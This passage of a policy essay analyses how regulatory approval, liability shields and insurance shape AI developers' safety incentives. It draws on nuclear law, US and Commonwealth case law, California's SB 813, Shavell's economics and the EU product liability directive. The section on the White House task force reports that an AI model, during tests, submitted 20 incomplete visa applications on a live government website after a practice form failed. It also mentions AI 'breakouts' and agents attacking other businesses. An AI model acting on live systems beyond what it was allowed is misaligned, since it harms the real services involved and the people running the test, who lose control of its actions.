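Nuclear power shows that a legislature can combine intensive official review with strict liability. The principle that a licence holder has prime responsibility for safety does not settle who pays for an accident, so separate treaties deal with compensation, chiefly the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. They make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and its licence is no defence. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, and victims claim against it alone, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident.

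In return, many countries limit what the operator has to pay. Britain's limit is rising in annual steps to €1.2 billion. In the United States, each site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which would raise roughly $16 billion in all. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

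In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a company running a federally licensed, heavily regulated nuclear plant could still be made to pay punitive damages under state law. A jury had ordered Kerr-McGee to pay $10 million in punitive damages after Karen Silkwood, a worker at its Oklahoma plutonium plant, was contaminated with plutonium. The company argued that only the federal government regulates nuclear safety, so a jury could not punish a licensed plant under state law. The majority disagreed because Congress had assumed that people injured in nuclear accidents could still use state law.

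American nuclear law is not entirely consistent about this. In lawsuits over Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court treated the government's limits on radiation doses as the standard of care, so a company that stayed within them would not have been negligent. An accident victim's claim against a licensed plant may therefore depend on official standards.

Strict liability did not make TEPCO, Fukushima's operator, careful. Japanese law made the company liable without limit, whether or not it was at fault, but required only 120 billion yen of financial security for the plant. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and TEPCO could pay it only with the government's financial support. Capped liability with guaranteed insurance may well give victims more than unlimited liability does, but it gives the company less reason to worry about harm above the cap.

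### Whether the regulator pays

In the United States, a regulator rarely pays when a product it approved kills someone, though people who say that approval moves responsibility to the regulator might expect it to. A federal statute lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over the exercise of a "discretionary function".

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) shows how much this exception covers. In 1973 a fire started in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 approaching Paris, and more than 120 people died. The airline and the victims' families argued that federal officials had certified the aircraft although its waste bin did not meet fire safety rules. The agency had only spot-checked the manufacturer's work. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. It held that deciding how much to check with limited staff was the kind of policy choice Congress had protected.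 It also stressed that the manufacturer had the duty to make the aircraft comply, while the agency only policed compliance.

An agency has less protection if it skips a step the law requires. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a two-month-old baby caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required safety data. The Court, again unanimous, let the case proceed because an official has no discretion to ignore a specific instruction.

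Under these cases, legislators must choose between giving a regulator specific duties, which may expose it to lawsuits, and giving it discretion, which probably protects it. Suppose a statute told an AI regulator to run every model a hundred times before approving it. If officials ran it only ten times, the hospital might be able to sue the government. If the statute told them only to test as they saw fit, the government would probably be safe from any lawsuit, whether they ran the model ten times or not at all. A regulator that wanted to avoid liability would therefore prefer vague duties, much as a developer that has to follow its own plan prefers vague promises.

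They also show that approval can remove the company's liability without transferring it to the regulator. When full approval bars a claim against the manufacturer and the agency's decision was discretionary, the injured person may get nothing from either. Congress avoided this for childhood vaccines with a 1986 law that restricts lawsuits against manufacturers but pays injured children from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. Nothing similar exists for most approved medical devices.

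English and New Zealand courts have disagreed about whether local councils should compensate owners for defective buildings the councils approved. In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990), a council had approved the foundations of a house on the advice of consulting engineers, who missed errors in the calculations. The foundations cracked, and the owner sold the house for £35,000 less than its undamaged value. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council did not have to compensate him for this financial loss. The judges overruled the court's 1977 decision, partly because they thought Parliament should decide how far to protect home buyers. They left open whether a council would be liable if a building it had negligently approved injured someone.

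New Zealand's courts refused to follow. In *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin*, a council inspector had passed inadequate foundations for a house built in 1972, and the owner discovered the problem 17 years later. The New Zealand Court of Appeal made the council pay. In 1996 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, upheld the decision. It accepted that New Zealanders had long relied on councils to check houses, and that a country's courts could take such expectations into account.

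This rule became expensive when thousands of newer houses turned out to leak. A 2009 estimate for the government put the cost at about NZ$11 billion. Approval moved the cost of companies' mistakes to the councils that had approved their work, because many builders had gone out of business and, under joint and several liability, anyone partly responsible for a loss may have to pay all of it. If repairs cost $500,000 and a court finds the builder 80% responsible and the council 20%, the council pays the full $500,000 if the builder is bankrupt.

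In August 2025 the New Zealand government announced plans to replace this with proportionate liability, under which the council in the example would pay only $100,000. Ministers argued that councils had become slow and overcautious because they feared paying for other people's mistakes. But the homeowner would lose the remaining $400,000 unless the builder had insurance, so the reform's success depends heavily on warranties and compulsory cover.

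An AI regulator would face the same problem on a larger scale. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, joint and several liability could leave taxpayers paying the entire loss because officials had missed a weak test. Proportionate liability would spare taxpayers most of that bill but leave the hospital and its patients to bear it.

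## Liability in AI laws and bills, and what it does to a developer's incentives

A legislature can specify how much an approval counts in a lawsuit instead of leaving judges to infer it from a statute's wording. California's legislators tried three approaches in eighteen months while drafting Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which concerns private bodies that assess AI systems. In March 2025, the bill would have let a certificate from such a body defeat a claim against the developer. Under the law the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a jury can hear about an audit but doesn't have to accept it as proof of anything.

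### How SB 813 lost its shield

Under the March 2025 version of the California bill, the state's Attorney General would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage would have had a complete defence if the product was certified at the time of the injury, unless the misconduct was intentional.

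This defence would also have protected companies that use a developer's certified AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee thought that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that knew of none could hardly have caused harm on purpose. That legal incentive is different from the problem Robens worried about, which was that people would stop looking because they felt safe.

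The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for customers. A developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to do more than keep it. The committee contrasted this with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have set a floor for AI safety where the new bill set a ceiling. A coalition of advocacy groups also objected that a developer would stay protected while the certifier was withdrawing the developer's certificate or the Attorney General was removing the certifier.

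There was a reasonable case for the shield, although the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Certification would be voluntary, so California had to offer developers a reason to seek it. In return for the shield, developers would have to exercise "heightened care" and let the certifier audit them before and after release. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill because they thought independent specialists could keep safety standards up to date more easily than a government agency. If the certifiers had demanded more care than developers take under the threat of a lawsuit, the public might have been better off. The committee replied that the trust of customers and government buyers might be a sufficient reward.

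Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had been careful until the injured person introduced admissible evidence to the contrary. The presumption protected only developers and was much weaker than the defence. In the hospital's case, a statistician's testimony that ten test runs were too few might have overcome it. The bill still stalled in committee on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025).

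McNerney brought it back in a different form, and in July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded his agreement to the audit wording that became law. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit was performed under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. The wording does not require a favourable result, so the hospital could presumably use a critical audit against the developer. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The law also disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system, and no developer needs an audit to operate in California.

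This is close to the rule that American courts already apply to regulatory compliance, as California's consumer lawyers pointed out in 2025. The words "not conclusive" seem to make one change, which is to rule out the exception that sometimes lets courts treat compliance as conclusive. The state agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier, so courts may not see many of these audits for some time.

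### What one more safeguard is worth to the developer

An example with invented figures can illustrate how these versions affect a developer's behaviour. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a better monitoring system would reduce that chance to 0.2% at a cost to the developer of $15 million. Expected harm would fall by $30 million, from $50 million to $20 million, so the system is worth buying from the public's point of view.

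The developer saves only the part of this harm that it would have had to pay for. If *q* is the chance that a court would make it pay, and *W* is the most it can pay, then it saves money by buying the safeguard only if

(0.005 − 0.002) × *q* × (the smaller of $10 billion and *W*) > $15 million.

| The developer's position | What the safeguard saves it | Does it spend the $15 million? |
|---|---|---|
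| Approval is a full defence | Nothing | No |
| A court would hold it liable 80% of the time, and it can pay in full | $24 million | Yes |
| A court would hold it liable 40% of the time, and it can pay in full | $12 million | No |
| A court would always hold it liable, but it can pay only $2 billion | $6 million | No |

A developer that can pay damages in full would buy the safeguard only if its chance of being held liable is above 50%, and one that is certain to be held liable would buy it only if it can pay more than $5 billion. The two factors multiply, so for a developer with an 80% chance of liability and $2 billion to pay with, the safeguard would reduce expected liability by only $4.8 million.

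The calculation assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, cares only about its average costs, and faces either the whole $10 billion of harm or none. It also assumes that the safeguard doesn't change the chance of liability. It leaves out fines, lost customers and employees' consciences, any of which might lead a real company to buy the safeguard.

Changing that last assumption produces the best argument for the original SB 813. Without the safeguard, the developer with a 40% chance of liability has an expected liability of 0.5% × 40% × $10 billion, or $20 million. Suppose that a certifier refuses it a certificate until it installs the safeguard, and that the certificate is a full defence. The developer would then spend $15 million on the safeguard to avoid $20 million in expected liability. The defence would therefore lead it to install a safeguard that ordinary liability would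 not. A negligence rule that reliably cleared every developer with the safeguard would have the same effect.

But the certificate also removes the developer's reason to buy the next safeguard. Suppose engineers later find a $5 million improvement that would cut the remaining risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, saving $10 million in expected harm. A developer facing an 80% chance of liability would buy it, because it would reduce the developer's expected liability by $8 million. A developer with a full defence would gain nothing from it, so the public would get the improvement only if the certifier knew about it and required it. In the example of the ten test runs, the better tools appeared after the release.

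A liability shield also gives little incentive to a company that couldn't pay the full damages. If the developer is certain to be liable but has only $2 billion, its expected bill is $10 million, so it won't spend $15 million to get a certificate. A regulator could still make the safeguard a condition of permission to operate. A company just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue might struggle to pay even $2 billion.

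Insurance could partly solve this. An insurer that covered the full $10 billion and could check the developer's precautions would charge about $30 million less once the safeguard was in place, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But such cover is hard to find. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, warns that a developer's cyber policy will not automatically cover attacks that its AI agents launch on other businesses. Professional error policies generally require a claim that the developer did something wrong, which may be hard to show when an agent acted unexpectedly. Legislators could require adequate insurance, as nuclear law does.

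### Shavell on using liability and regulation together

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more than officials about their own risks. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after someone has been harmed. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm, or would probably escape a lawsuit because nobody could trace the harm to it.

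Frontier AI seems to fit both descriptions, since developers know the most about their models but might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* shows why a country might want both liability and regulation. In his model, a regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets a single standard that is too lax for some and too strict for others. Liability alone fails because companies sometimes escape it or can't pay. When the country uses both, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires.

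In the example above, a regulator could require the $15 million safeguard, which three of the four developers in the table would not otherwise buy. The regulator would not need to know about the $5 million improvement if the developer faced a high enough chance of liability to buy it voluntarily.

Shavell opposed making compliance with regulations a full defence against liability, because companies would then have no reason to do more than the regulations require. He also thought that a breach should not always count as negligence, because a rule may be too strict for an unusually safe company. SB 813 as signed is consistent with both points.

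However, the combination works only if liability is a real threat. To a developer that can pay only $2 billion, the second improvement is worth at most $2 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. The regulator then has to find and require almost every worthwhile safeguard, although it may know least about the dangers that could bankrupt a developer. Shavell also assumes that companies simply weigh costs, so his argument can't settle whether engineers check their work less carefully once an official has approved it, which was what worried Robens most.

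### Protection in return for disclosure

A law can protect a company from liability without requiring an official to approve its work. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from certain claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date documents describing how its model works, how it performed in tests and where it is known to fail. Nobody in government would have to accept the documents before the protection applied. The developer would still be liable for recklessness or fraud.

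The reasoning behind the RISE Act is that a doctor who has read about a model's weaknesses is well placed to protect her patient from them. This is plausible for a doctor who chooses the tool and can check its answers. Disclosing the weaknesses would not help a hospital that criminals attack with a model, because the hospital never chose that model. But the Act would not normally protect the developer from the hospital's claim, because nobody was using the model to provide the hospital with a professional service.

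Within its limits, though, the shield would protect a developer that was candid even if it had been careless. A developer could disclose that it had run a weak test ten times, decline to buy the $15 million safeguard and still qualify. It might lose customers because of the disclosure, but the law would have removed much of the threat of damages.

### The White House and companies that report incidents

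President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy, and it began by stressing developers' responsibility. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the group told developers that month to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. One of Anthropic's models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests, after the practice version of the form failed to load. The group's head, Jay Clayton, rejected the idea that a developer could blame its AI's independence. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

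By November the group was also considering legal relief, but accounts differ over who would receive it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the group discussed how critical businesses, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the group encouraged regulators not to take action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, says the relief is meant to encourage AI companies themselves to report incidents. It adds that the group asked agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months, possibly longer.

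The difference matters because a bank that criminals attack with AI is a victim, while the developer may have caused the problem. Relief for the developer would weaken its incentives, at least to the extent that it feared fines, whereas relief for the bank does not affect them.

On the last two accounts, the relief would come from agencies choosing not to enforce their own rules. An agency's decision not to fine a developer doesn't cancel the hospital's private claim for damages. The earlier calculation left out fines, so the developer would still make the same decision about the $15 million safeguard.

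Legislators have a good reason to be more lenient with companies that report incidents, since a company that expects a fine for everything it admits will admit less. CNA notes that AI firms disclosed some of the year's breakouts weeks or months late, and a few only after independent researchers had found them. But legislators could encourage reporting and still hold companies liable for the harm, for instance by forbidding agencies to use a voluntary report as evidence against the company that made it. That would remove this reason to hide incidents while preserving the incentive to prevent them.

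### Bills that would narrow or widen liability

The federal government has not settled on an approach to AI liability. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation over AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some senators have proposed limiting major technology firms' liability and states' power to take action against them. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC argues that this would be a bad time to do so because of the threats AI poses to data security.

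Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The hospital is one such third party, since it never had a contract with the developer. Trahan has kept the bill separate from the FRONTIER Act, which covers oversight of developers.

Anthropic's draft bill shows why legislators should deal with liability even in a law that requires no approval. Under the bill, a federal judge would decide whether to stop a dangerous model. If the judge refused to stop it and the model later caused a catastrophe, the developer would want the jury to know. But the judge would have ruled on the evidence of danger at the time, not on whether the developer had tested its model properly. A clause like SB 813's could require courts to treat the refusal as relevant but not conclusive.

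Outside evaluators could have the opposite effect on a trial. Anthropic proposed in a June 2026 policy framework, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that evaluators publish reviews of a developer's risk reports and note any disagreement with the reports' main claims. A review that criticised the ten test runs would help the hospital show that the developer knew about the weakness, so the developer would have a reason to fix it.

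Legislators also have to define the terms that trigger liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one proposed framework for attaching its liability provisions to "severe risk" without defining the phrase. Until a court interpreted the phrase, a developer could not tell whether its chance of having to pay was closer to 80% or 40%. With the figures above, that difference determines whether the developer buys the safeguard.

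### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union has made it easier to sue over AI without requiring anyone to approve a developer's plan. Its new product liability directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

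The directive also helps victims prove a defect, which could be very difficult for somebody who has never seen the developer's tests. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. Criminals' contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim.

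Approval is not a general defence. The directive's defence of compliance with legal requirements would be hard to use for a safety plan that the developer wrote and a regulator merely accepted, though it might be easier to use if a licence had dictated the design. The developer can usually also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available while it controlled the product. Another defence protects a developer whose product was probably not defective when it went on the market, but it does not cover a defect that results from failing to supply a necessary safety update, if the developer controlled the updates. A developer that ignored the improved hacking tools after release might therefore be liable.

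For harm on this scale, the directive's main weakness is that only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. Patients could seek compensation for their injuries, but the hospital would have to sue under national law for its ruined computers and lost income. Suppose patients' claims made up $3 billion of the $10 billion of harm, and the developer had a 90% chance of having to pay them. The $15 million safeguard would then save the developer only $8.1 million, so the directive alone would not make the safeguard worth buying.

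### Choosing the two separately

Existing laws and proposals combine approval and liability in every possible way:

| | Injured people can generally sue | The company has a shield |
|---|---|---|
| **No official approval needed** | Frontier AI in the EU, under the new directive | AI that professionals use, under the RISE Act |
| **Official approval needed** | Nuclear plants | Medical devices with full FDA approval |

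A legislator who wants a regulator to accept developers' safety plans, but fears that acceptance will weaken developers' responsibility, can write into the same law that acceptance is relevant evidence but never a defence. Opponents of approval can't assume that a law requiring developers only to file their plans will keep them liable, because Congress could grant a liability shield to developers who publish a plan as easily as to those who get a permit.

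The choice is probably easier to make openly at the start than to correct later. If the statute doesn't mention damages, the outcome may depend on whether a court interprets a word like "requirements" to include them, as the court did in the burst catheter case.
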